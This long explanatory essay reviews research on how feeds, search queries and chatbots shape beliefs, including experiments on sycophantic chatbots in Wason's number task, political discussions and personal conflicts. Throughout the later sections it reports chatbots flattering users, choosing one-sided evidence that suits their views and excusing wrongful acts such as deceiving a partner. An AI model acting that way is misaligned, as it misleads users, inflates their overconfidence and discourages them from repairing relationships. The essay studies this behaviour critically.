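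Most later experiments have not found a backfire. Levy's offers of opposing news on Facebook slightly reduced hostility. Even when other researchers paid liberals to read Breitbart and conservatives to read Mother Jones, they found little sign that the readers' views hardened. Broockman and Kalla, in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, found that Fox News viewers learned from opposing television news and moderated some of their views. Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, exposed people in Türkiye to online media from the other side for seven months and also found evidence of moderation.

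None of these experiments repeated the bot design, so they don't show that the original result was a fluke. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points out that Levy used news outlets, while Bail and colleagues used opinion leaders. A politician's tweet may be more likely than a newspaper article to insult the reader's party, even when both oppose the reader's view. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment makes this a plausible explanation for the different results, though it measured feelings towards a party and the Twitter experiment measured policy opinions.

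Theorists disagree about what a backfire would mean for feeds. Araújo notes that the repulsion model described earlier fits the Twitter result but can't explain why only Republicans moved, because it treats both sides alike. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of models and experiments, argues that models with a backfire effect should explain why it happens. The review also describes an experiment by Mäs and Flache that supports the rival argument-exchange models, which don't need repulsion.

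Platforms have better evidence for using a language model to move hostile posts down than for using one to add opposing views of any kind. Opposing views usually seem to do little harm and can help a little, but their source and tone may matter. A sleep doctor's patient explanation and a comedian's video mocking people who fear routers would add equal variety to Ruth's feed, but the video might only make her more defensive.

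## Leading questions put to search engines and chatbots

When Ruth asks why Wi-Fi ruins sleep, her question already contains her belief, which a feed would have to infer from what she watches. Eugina Leung, a marketing researcher at Tulane University, became interested in this when she had a cold. In PsyPost's *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble*, she recalls that searching for "cold medicine side effects" gave her much more alarming results than searching for "best medicine for cold symptoms".

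Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies with 9,906 participants in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. They use "narrow search effect" to mean that people type queries that presume what they already believe, the search engine returns the results most relevant to those words, and the belief stays largely unchanged. This can happen without personalisation, because people with different beliefs type different words.

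### What people type and what they get back

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, and wrote a search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. The share of terms that leaned either way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The direction of the terms correlated with people's beliefs on all six topics, but only weakly (0.13 to 0.24).

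The correlation rose to 0.34 among 713 other people who chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed. Most leading questions therefore seem unintentional and resemble a positive test strategy more than a wish to avoid disagreement.

To test how search results affect beliefs, the researchers randomly assigned people different search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad" on Google. Across six topics and 1,658 people, beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned term. The difference ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. The terms themselves didn't cause this, since beliefs did not differ when 251 people saw identical results about caffeine under different search terms.

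The results also affected a real choice. Dutch students who had searched for the health benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one 52% of the time, compared with 36% for those who had searched for its risks.

Chatbot answers had a similar effect. Another 774 people read ChatGPT's answer to one of the slanted queries, when it was running GPT-3.5. Their beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation depending on the query's slant, even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view.

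These differences are large because the researchers gave people opposite queries. Most people write neutral queries on their own, so the effect in ordinary searching should be smaller. In an experiment with 751 people, half searched for the health effects of caffeine in their own words, and the other half used the term "caffeine health benefits and risks". When people used their own words, each extra point of belief before the search was associated with 0.64 extra points afterwards. With the set term, the figure was 0.55, so people largely kept their earlier beliefs even after a balanced search. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but the wording of people's queries accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%.

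### Broader answers to the same question

Asking people to correct for their own wording helped only partly. In an experiment with 130 people, a second search did not weaken the link between earlier and later beliefs. In a larger one, before searching, some participants considered how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. This narrowed the gap in beliefs between those who searched for the benefits of caffeine and those who searched for its risks from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

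Leung and Urminsky then changed the answers instead. They built a chatbot on ChatGPT and had 793 people ask it how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other gave a balanced answer with several perspectives. Both were limited to about 250 words. People who got the balanced answer were more positive about ageing (3.98 versus 3.40) and found the answer just as useful and relevant. A search engine that mixed positive and negative results had a similar effect.

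These comparisons use people's average beliefs after the search. They show that a broader answer can change beliefs, but not that people who start with opposite beliefs end up closer together. The caffeine experiment with 751 people is better evidence that they do, though the effect was modest.

Broader answers are also not always more accurate. A broader answer to Ruth's question about Wi-Fi would help her if it included the sleep doctor's explanation, but a neighbour who asked for evidence that routers are safe would get more of the claims that worried Ruth. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge this problem, and Leung told Biz New Orleans (*Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*) that researchers need to find out when broader results would expose people to inaccurate content. The effect may also be weaker in politics, where people resist changing their minds.

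Chatbots that search the web write their own queries. The early AI version of Microsoft's Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it didn't broaden every query, and the narrow search effect persisted for caffeine. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) finds that chatbots take search terms from earlier parts of the conversation as well as the latest message, and that their queries become more specific from one search to the next. Such a chatbot could remove the slant from Ruth's question, but it could also carry her theory from an earlier message into a search that she never sees.

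### A search box compared with a conversation

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether people ask more one-sided questions in a conversation with a chatbot than in a search box. They used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, when chatbots that search were new. In the first of two experiments, 115 Americans researched universal health care, student debt, or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants made at least three queries and then wrote a short essay.

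One group used an ordinary search engine that returned a list of articles. The other two used a chatbot, one with links to its sources and one without. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents per topic, and the chatbot had instructions to stay neutral.

The researchers took the percentage of each person's queries that favoured their own side and subtracted the percentage that favoured the other side. The average was 1.5 points with the search engine, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that showed sources. Chatbot users made about 3.5 queries each, so the two chatbot averages each amount to roughly half a query per person.

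Participants' stated attitudes didn't change in any group, and their essays were equally one-sided. But when they later read one new article from each side, chatbot users showed a stronger preference than search-engine users for the article that matched their views. On a five-point scale, participants' agreement with the two articles differed by 1.8 to 1.9 points among chatbot users and 0.8 among search-engine users. Sharma, Liao and Xiao treat this as a form of polarization, despite the unchanged attitudes.

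Search-engine users may have been as selective overall as chatbot users. They had to choose which articles to open, and on average they clicked on 4.48 that agreed with them and 3.28 that disagreed, so 58% of their clicks on articles that took a side went to ones that agreed with them. Chatbot users had no list of articles to choose from, so more of their selective exposure may have shown up in their questions.

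In the second experiment, 148 new participants used a chatbot that took a side. It retrieved only neutral documents and documents supporting that side, and was instructed to answer accordingly. The researchers compared them with the chatbot users from the first experiment, so they did not randomly assign everyone at the same time.

| Outcome | Chatbot agreed | Chatbot was neutral | Chatbot disagreed |
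|---|---|---|---|
| Own-side queries minus other-side queries | 42.9 points | 15.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Own-side sentences minus other-side sentences in essay | 51.7 points | 34.8 points | 15.6 points |
| Attitude change towards own side (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The agreeable chatbot strongly affected what people asked, though some of the extra questions may have been follow-ups to what it had told them. Its effect on attitudes was smaller and less certain (p = 0.053 compared with the neutral chatbot). A chatbot that disagreed made people's essays somewhat more balanced but did not detectably change their questions or attitudes.

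Participants noticed when the chatbot was biased against their views, but those whose chatbot was biased in favour of their views did not rate it as significantly more biased than the neutral one. If this is typical, users can't be relied on to report bias that reinforces their beliefs.

Links to sources made no difference to how one-sided people's questions were. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) built on this experiment by assigning people to one of five chatbot interfaces to test whether the way a chatbot presents its sources matters.

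### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The experiments on search changed which side of an issue people read about. It is hard to tell from them whether anyone moved closer to the truth, because there is no agreed answer on student debt. A number puzzle makes this easier to test because it has a correct answer.

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

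Six students announced the correct rule on their first try, and 22 announced a wrong one first. One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four fitted the rule, and she announced that each number was two more than the last. After learning that this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. She went through two more versions of the same idea before she tried 1-4-9 and found the rule.

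Every triple that rises by two also rises, so testing more of them could not have shown her the mistake. She needed to test a triple that broke her own rule and still got a "yes". The students who were right the first time had tested more triples, 8 on average compared with 3.7, and a much larger share of their triples conflicted with the ideas they were considering.

### When positive tests work

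Wason designed the task so that confirming evidence would mislead people. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that in other settings it is often sensible to use a positive test strategy, which means testing cases where the hypothesis predicts a "yes". These tests can still prove the hypothesis wrong, because the answer may be "no".

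Suppose that 50 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a rare allergy. A doctor's rule of thumb also picks out 50 patients, 30 of whom have the allergy. The rule is therefore wrong about 20 of the 50 patients it picks and 20 of the 950 it doesn't. Testing a patient the rule picks, called a positive test, has a 40% chance of revealing a mistake, compared with about 2% for a patient it doesn't pick. The positive test is therefore 19 times as likely to show that the rule is wrong.

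If a hypothesis and the truth each cover about the same share *p* of all cases, a positive test is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to find a mistake as a negative one. Positive tests therefore have the advantage whenever *p* is below one half. In *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy*, Navarro and Perfors likewise find positive testing close to optimal when the possible rules each cover less than half of all cases.

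Wason's rule covers only about a sixth of all triples, but his students' hypotheses were far narrower and lay entirely inside it. Ruth checks only the nights when the router was on, which would mislead her in the same way if she slept badly every night for some other reason.

How a question is framed can also make the strategy work better. Klayman and Ha describe an experiment in which people had to find two rules, one for "DAX" triples and one for "MED" triples. DAX meant increasing numbers and MED meant everything else, so the puzzle was logically the same as Wason's. People still mostly ran positive tests, but they tested both rules this way, and many more of them succeeded.

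### Evidence drawn from the user's own rule

In Wason's task, people choose the cases and the experimenter gives truthful answers. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked what happens when a chatbot instead chooses cases that suit the user's hypothesis. Their mathematical analysis assumes an ideal reasoner with no confirmation bias.

Let *q*(*h*) be the probability that a user gives to rule *h* after seeing 2-4-6. The user states one rule, *s*, and the chance of stating any particular rule equals the probability the user gives it. The chatbot then picks an example *d* from those that fit *s*, with probability P(*d* | *s*). The user believes that the example comes from the true rule and updates by Bayes' theorem:

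new probability of *h* = P(*d* | *h*)·*q*(*h*) / Σ P(*d* | *h*′)·*q*(*h*′)

where the sum runs over all the rules the user is considering. To find the average result, multiply this by the chance that example *d* turns up, and add up over all examples. That chance is Σ P(*d* | *s*)·*q*(*s*), which is the same sum as the one under the fraction line, so the two cancel:

average new probability of *h* = Σ P(*d* | *h*)·*q*(*h*) = *q*(*h*)

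The last step works because the probabilities of all the examples under rule *h* add up to 1. On average, users' beliefs stay exactly the same. The chatbot draws its examples from those beliefs, so the examples turn up as often as the beliefs predict and contain no information about the true rule.

Each individual can still become much surer. Suppose there are two possible rules, a narrow one that allows 50 triples and a broad one that allows 5,000, including those 50. Each of the 50 has a 1 in 50 chance of being the example if the narrow rule is true, and a 1 in 5,000 chance if the broad rule is true. Seeing one of them therefore favours the narrow rule by 100 to 1.

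Suppose 1,000 users think the two rules are equally likely, and the broad one is true. Half of them state the narrow rule. The chatbot shows each of these 500 a triple that fits it, and they become 99% sure of the narrow rule. The other 500 state the broad rule, and each sees a triple from the full 5,000. By chance, about five of them see one that also fits the narrow rule, and they become 99% sure of the narrow rule too. The remaining 495 or so see a triple that rules it out.

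| Where the chatbot's example comes from | Users 99% sure of the narrow rule | Users certain of the broad rule | Average belief in the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's stated rule | 505 | 495 | 50% |
| The true rule | 10 | 990 | 1% |

Everyone shown examples from their own rules goes from undecided to nearly certain, and about half are wrong. When the examples come from the true rule instead, 99% are right after a single triple.

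The finding that average belief stays the same assumes that people state each rule with a probability equal to their belief in it. If everyone instead stated the rule they thought more likely, users who gave the narrow rule a 60% chance would all state it, see a triple that fits, and end up more than 99% sure of it. The group's average belief would move toward the wrong rule, so the chatbot would make the group less accurate as well as more certain.

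In this analysis, the user's only error is to treat the examples as independent evidence. Someone who knew that the chatbot was working from the stated rule would learn nothing from the examples and have no reason to become more certain. If a user becomes more certain after talking to an agreeable chatbot, that therefore does not prove confirmation bias, for much the same reason that believing a claim more strongly after repeated videos does not.

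### Five chatbots and 557 players

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people recruited online, using a version of Wason's task in which the rule was "all three numbers must be even". In the first of three rounds, participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. In each of the next two rounds, the chatbot, GPT-5.1-Chat, gave them a new triple, and they again guessed the rule and rated their guess. The median participant took 5.4 minutes.

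The chatbot's instructions differed between five groups. For someone who proposed "increases by 2", the rule-confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12, while the rule-disconfirming one might show 2-8-14. A third chatbot took triples of even numbers from a prepared random list, whatever the participant said. The default and agreeable chatbots had no instructions on how to choose triples, but the agreeable one praised the participant's thinking enthusiastically, as in an earlier experiment on political attitudes.

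| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Rule disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | – |
| Rule confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The confidence figures are changes in points from the first round to the third. The paper's text gives no average for the agreeable chatbot, whose result fell between the two extremes.

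People who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. They also lost most of their confidence. The drop was usually justified, because about 70% of them still had the wrong rule at the end. Among people who used the rule-confirming chatbot, those who never found the rule became 10.5 points more confident on average.

Mistakes were harder to discover in this task than they would have been in Wason's procedure. As Klayman and Ha point out, someone who believes the rule is "increases by 2" when it is actually "three even numbers" can discover the mistake by testing a triple that fits their guess, such as 1-3-5, because the answer would be "no". Batista and Griffiths' participants couldn't propose triples, and the confirming chatbot showed them only triples that fit both their guess and the true rule.

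### Was the default chatbot being sycophantic?

The contrast between random and default examples is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparisons that would explain it are less clear. Participants who used the disconfirming chatbot did not find the rule significantly more often than those who used the confirming one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 14.5 points in favour of disconfirming examples to 2.9 points in favour of confirming ones.

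One possible reason is that a counterexample can leave most of a wrong idea intact. The triple 2-8-14 contradicts "increases by 2", but it rises in equal steps, so a participant could switch to "equal steps" and be wrong again. A random triple such as 40-12-86 rules out both order and spacing as parts of the rule. Disagreement from a chatbot may therefore help less than evidence chosen without regard to what the user thinks.

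Batista and Griffiths also report that the default and confirming chatbots had statistically equivalent effects. For discovery, this means that any difference was probably smaller than 11.9 percentage points, which is a wide margin when the rates are 5.9% and 8.4%. The 8.2-point gap between the default and disconfirming chatbots is also within that margin, yet they count it as a real difference (p = 0.043 in a one-sided test).

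The result for the agreeable chatbot is the hardest to explain by sycophancy. This chatbot flattered people, but 11.8% of them found the rule, twice the rate for the default chatbot, although the paper reports no test of that difference. Praise by itself did not make people worse at the task, and the choice of examples seems to have mattered more.

It is also uncertain whether the default chatbot chose its examples to suit the user. A model that has just seen 2-4-6 might offer 8-10-12 because that continues the pattern, whatever rule the participant proposed. Batista and Griffiths list this pressure towards consistency as one possible cause, along with training on human ratings and a tendency to interpret a request for help as a request for verification. The discovery rates can't separate these causes, but researchers could do so by checking whether the default chatbot's triples change when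 participants propose different rules.

Language models might also be poor at choosing informative tests for reasons unrelated to the user. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines models' own confirmation bias with a version of Wason's task in which the model proposes the triples and announces the rule.

Dropout was higher in the random group, where 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the rule-confirming group. People confused by random numbers may have given up, which would make the random group look more successful than it was. But even if 16% of that group had left without an answer, and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

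The gap in confidence between the random and default groups was 62 points, but more than nine-tenths of it came from people losing confidence when given random numbers. The default chatbot raised confidence by 5.4 points out of 100 after only two new examples, a small but statistically significant increase. A longer exchange might raise confidence further or make people suspicious.

The experiment used abstract number rules, and participants had nothing at stake. Batista and Griffiths note that stronger prior beliefs might be harder to shift in politics or personal life, but that the effect could also be stronger there because developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence. Real questions also rarely come with a list of random examples that are all correct. For Ruth, the nearest equivalent would be to toss a coin each night to decide whether the router stays on, and to keep a sleep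 diary every night for several weeks. A chatbot could suggest this test as easily as it lists reasons to blame the router.

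## Agreeable chatbots on political issues and personal quarrels

People care more about gun control, or about who was at fault in a quarrel with a friend, than about a rule for even numbers, so agreement on those subjects might affect them differently. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, had 3,285 people talk to chatbots, most of them about divisive political issues. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts with 2,405 people. Both teams instructed some chatbots to side with the user and others to disagree. In both projects, people ended up surer of themselves after agreement than after disagreement. Only Rathje and colleagues also included an ordinary chatbot and a control group.

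### Four political issues

In the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues, 1,083 Americans rated how much they supported gun control and how certain they were, both before and after a short discussion with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate and affirm participants' perspectives in one group, and to question participants' beliefs and open them up to other perspectives in another. A third group used the chatbot without added instructions (an "unprompted" chatbot). The control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

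The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, the newer GPT-5, and three other issues: abortion, immigration and universal health care. The researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans fairly even in each experiment (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*).

Iyer reports that the agreeing chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeing chatbot lowered certainty and reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These are small averages. Average extremity would have risen about as much if one participant in ten had become 27 points more extreme and nobody else had changed. However, many people already hold extreme views on gun control, and someone at the end of a scale can become less extreme but not more, so the agreeing chatbot may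 have had a larger effect on people who started with less extreme views.

The agreeing chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits. Landymore (2026), in *Evidence Grows That AI Chatbots Are Dunning-Kruger Machines*, lists the traits as intelligent, moral, empathic, informed, kind and insightful, and reports that people rated themselves lower on them after talking to a disagreeing chatbot. A chat about immigration contains little evidence of how kind someone is compared with other people, so the participants probably weren't reasoning carefully from what they had read.

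Reports differ on whether the disagreeing chatbots moderated anyone's politics. Landymore wrote in February 2026 that they hardly changed political beliefs, but according to the paper's abstract, which is the better guide to the overall result, they reduced both extremity and certainty. The researchers do not seem to have changed their findings in between, because Iyer had already reported the 2.28-point fall in October 2025. The confusion may have arisen because the effect was clearer in some comparisons than in others. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) write more cautiously that chatbots instructed to agree or disagree "sometimes shift" the attitudes people report.

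The unprompted GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the experiments as finding no effect of standard models. With about 270 people in each group, the first experiment could have failed to detect an effect half as large as the agreeing chatbot's. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that an ordinary chat about gun control makes people more extreme.

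### One-sided facts and validation

An agreeing chatbot usually tells people that their view is reasonable and gives them reasons to hold it. In their third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues separated the validation from the reasons, using GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. They left out the unprompted chatbot and made two versions each of the agreeing and disagreeing ones. One version of each gave facts about the issue, and the other only validated or disagreed.

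When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to an agreeing one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to a disagreeing one. When the chatbots gave no facts, Iyer reports no difference between the two groups. How much people enjoyed the conversation depended mainly on whether the chatbot validated them. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts change attitudes, while validation makes the conversation pleasant.

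This conclusion is plausible, but the comparison has limits. Part of the gap between the two chatbots that gave facts may have arisen because opposing facts made people more moderate, not because agreeable facts made them more extreme. Each version also had only about 200 to 300 users, so the researchers could have missed a small effect of validation alone. Still, the result fits the number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths, in which praise alone did not make people worse at finding the rule.

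As in Batista and Griffiths' analysis, one-sided facts can mislead even someone with no confirmation bias. Suppose Ruth's chatbot describes four studies that all found that routers disturb sleep. If the research were evenly split, four studies picked at random would all support her theory only 1 time in 16. She will therefore take them as strong evidence unless she realises that the chatbot chose them to suit her.

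Checking each study wouldn't reveal the problem, since all four could be real and accurately described. Training the chatbot to stop complimenting users might not solve it. The chatbot would be less pleasant to talk to, but it could have the same effect on beliefs if it still chose facts to suit the user.

### How often chatbots side with the user

Political issues are a special case because many people expect chatbots to be even-handed about them. Cheng and colleagues studied personal advice, where the user is often involved in a dispute and the chatbot gets only the user's account. Before running experiments on people, they measured how often existing chatbots affirm what users have done or plan to do.

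In an example from Fortune (2026), someone asked whether it was acceptable to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park for not providing bins and praised the person for looking for one. A person on Reddit answered that the park had no bins because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home.

The researchers tested eleven models: four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven with downloadable weights from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They used three collections of text, with 11,587 items in total:

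| Collection | Items | Actions affirmed by people | Actions affirmed by the models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writers were judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest actions | 6,560 | – | 47% |

The Reddit posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster behaved badly. The third collection included a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work. A language model classified each answer by whether it affirmed the action, and the researchers checked the classifications for reliability.

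The article's best-known result, that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, refers to percentage points. The Decoder reports that the individual models were 38 to 55 points above the human rate of 39% on requests for advice. On average, the models were therefore more than twice as likely as people to affirm the action. A relative increase of 49% would put the models' rate at only about 58%.

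However, these percentages leave out answers that neither explicitly affirmed the action nor explicitly declined to affirm it, and for the median model that was most answers. Only 885 answers to the 3,027 requests for advice counted towards the rate, and only 1,432 of the answers to the 6,560 harmful statements. A model that affirmed 87% of 885 actions would have affirmed about 770, or roughly a quarter of all the requests. The same calculation gives about a tenth for the harmful statements.

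The rate for people on Reddit had to be 0% because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts that the community had condemned. A model with no bias towards users would still score above zero if it sometimes misjudged a post or had more lenient standards than Reddit's voters. The researchers got similar results when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead, so it is less likely that an unusually strict forum explains the difference.

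A better test of bias towards the user is to present the same conflict from both sides. *When the market asks no price* reports that models tested this way on the ELEPHANT benchmark affirmed both sides in 48% of moral conflicts. Lenient standards can't fully explain that result, because a consistent judge who thinks one person was wrong should think so whoever tells the story.

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested included GPT-4o and others of its generation. More recent data from Anthropic suggest a lower rate in everyday use. For its report *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by Willison (2026), the company used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy, such as giving way when challenged or praising ideas too much, in people's conversations with Claude. The classifier flagged 9% of conversations about personal guidance, but 25% of those about relationships.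 The two studies can't show how much chatbots have improved, because they measured different things and most of the Claude users had presumably done nothing that a forum would condemn. But they suggest that relationships are a weak spot.

### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then tested how agreement affects people. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants didn't know the readers' verdict. They each read one reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict.

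In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had instructions to either endorse or disapprove of their actions. Afterwards, participants in all three experiments rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. They also rated the chatbot.

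The table shows the difference that agreement made, compared with disapproval, in points on scales from 1 to 7:

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment (804 people) | Imagined conflict, second experiment (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
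| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The messages participants wrote showed a similar effect. About 75% of participants who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with agreement.

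The effects on people's judgement of the conflict were much smaller when it was real. One likely reason is that people imagining a conflict know only what they have read about it, so a single reply can easily change their view. People who lived through a quarrel remember it in detail and have probably already decided who was to blame. The third experiment is therefore the best guide to what happens when people ask a chatbot about their own lives, even though its effects are the smallest.

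It is also the experiment where it is hardest to tell who was misled. In the imagined conflicts, most Reddit readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, so participants who became surer they were right moved away from that verdict. Nobody had judged the real conflicts. Suppose Ruth switches off the router one night without telling her flatmate, whose video call cuts out. An agreeing chatbot might persuade her that she was only protecting her health, and she might not apologise when she should. But if her flatmate had agreed in advance that the router would go off at eleven, a chatbot told to disapprove could push her into an apology she didn't owe. The experiment would count both cases as harm from the agreeing chatbot.

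The first two experiments also tested whether the effects depend on the tone of the advice or its apparent source. In one, some replies were warm and informal and others were neutral and machine-like. In the other, an AI system wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them and told others that an AI system had. Neither change significantly altered the effect of agreement on people's judgements. Participants trusted replies more when they were labelled as human, but replies labelled as AI influenced them about as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated therefore seems unlikely to protect users from this influence.

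A warm tone, like validation in the political experiment, did not detectably change what people believed. The content missing from the agreeing replies may matter more. These replies were significantly less likely to mention or consider the other person's perspective, which Cheng and colleagues suggest kept users focused on themselves. The researchers did not test whether adding that perspective to some of the agreeing replies would reduce the effect of agreement, but an experiment like the one that separated facts from validation could.

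### Why an agreeing chatbot can seem unbiased

Participants in the political experiments considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side. Sharma, Liao and Xiao found something similar with their chatbot that searched for documents. Participants in the experiments on personal conflicts also often described the agreeing chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

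One explanation is that people judge bias by comparing an answer with what they believe to be true. A woman convinced that stricter gun laws save lives will tend to see a chatbot as accurate when it presents evidence for this and slanted when it presents evidence against it. Lee Ross, one of the psychologists who ran the 1979 death-penalty experiment, helped develop this idea, which is called naive realism. It predicts that people will notice bias mainly when it goes against their own views.

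Missing information is harder to notice than a false statement. If a chatbot describes four studies, a user can check them, but won't realise that it left out a fifth without knowing about that study already. In a personal conflict, the chatbot lacks the other person's account unless the user supplies it.

The wording of the replies may also hide the agreement. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this unconventional but suggested that it seemed to come from a sincere wish to understand the relationship. The reply excuses the deception, but it contains no obvious flattery and sounds like a counsellor's measured opinion.

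People can recognise sycophancy when researchers ask about it directly. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) found that people rated highly sycophantic chatbots over two standard deviations more sycophantic than others, a very large difference. Users may therefore notice that a chatbot is being nice to them without concluding that its information is one-sided, because a chatbot can be both flattering and accurate. Sycophancy is also easier to recognise in highly sycophantic chatbots than in ordinary ones.

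This misjudgement may make agreement more persuasive. In the second experiment on imagined conflicts, agreement had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. But the researchers measured this opinion and did not assign it at random, so people may have called the adviser objective because they found its reply convincing.

### What an ordinary chatbot does

Conlon and Schwardmann point out that comparing a chatbot instructed to agree with one instructed to disagree can't show how using a chatbot differs from making a decision without one. Cheng and colleagues tested only these two conditions, so the criticism applies fully to their three experiments.

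In the experiment on real conflicts, the reported percentages imply an average belief in being right of about 5.2 out of 7 after agreement and 4.2 after disapproval. What each chatbot did depends on where people would have been without either, which the experiment did not measure. These are three of the possibilities:

| Average without a chatbot | Effect of the agreeing chatbot | Effect of the disapproving chatbot |
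|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 4.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5.2 | 0 | −1.0 |

In the first case, agreement makes people self-righteous. In the last, agreement has no effect, and the whole difference arises because criticism makes people reconsider. This is plausible, since people who recall a quarrel often already think they were right.

In their political experiments, Rathje and colleagues included a control group that talked about pets, so they could measure the effects of agreement and disagreement separately. The gap in extremity between the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots was 4.96 points, but only 2.68 of those points came from agreement. Without the control group, the effect of agreement would have looked almost twice as large. If the 1.03-point difference in the real conflicts divided in the same proportions, agreement would account for about 0.56 points, but quarrels may not work like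 politics.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song (2026) reports that about 33% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that reinforced their view, 31% after a balanced one and 59% after one that opposed them. This suggests that disagreement can account for much of the difference between groups given reinforcing and opposing chatbots. But these figures don't show whether people became more extreme or more moderate.

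Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, explaining that participants often interpreted "neutral" replies as quietly affirming what they had done. This is a reasonable argument against using a neutral chatbot as the baseline, but it doesn't explain why no group recalled a conflict and rated it without discussing it with a chatbot, or talked to one about dogs and cats.

The researchers have a better reply to the objection that nobody uses a chatbot with such instructions. They checked that their agreeing chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. The paper's October 2025 preprint, which covered 1,604 people and lacked the experiment on human and AI advisers, already included this check. If the rates also match in real conversations, the agreeing chatbot is a fair stand-in for an ordinary one, and the experiment would show that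 people who discuss a quarrel with an ordinary chatbot end up surer of themselves than they would with a critical one. It would still not show that they end up surer than if they had talked to nobody.

Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot might ask a friend instead. Friends often take each other's side and may be gentler than the strangers on Reddit whose verdicts served as the human standard. None of these experiments compared chatbots' advice with advice from friends, which would better show what people lose or gain by turning to a chatbot.

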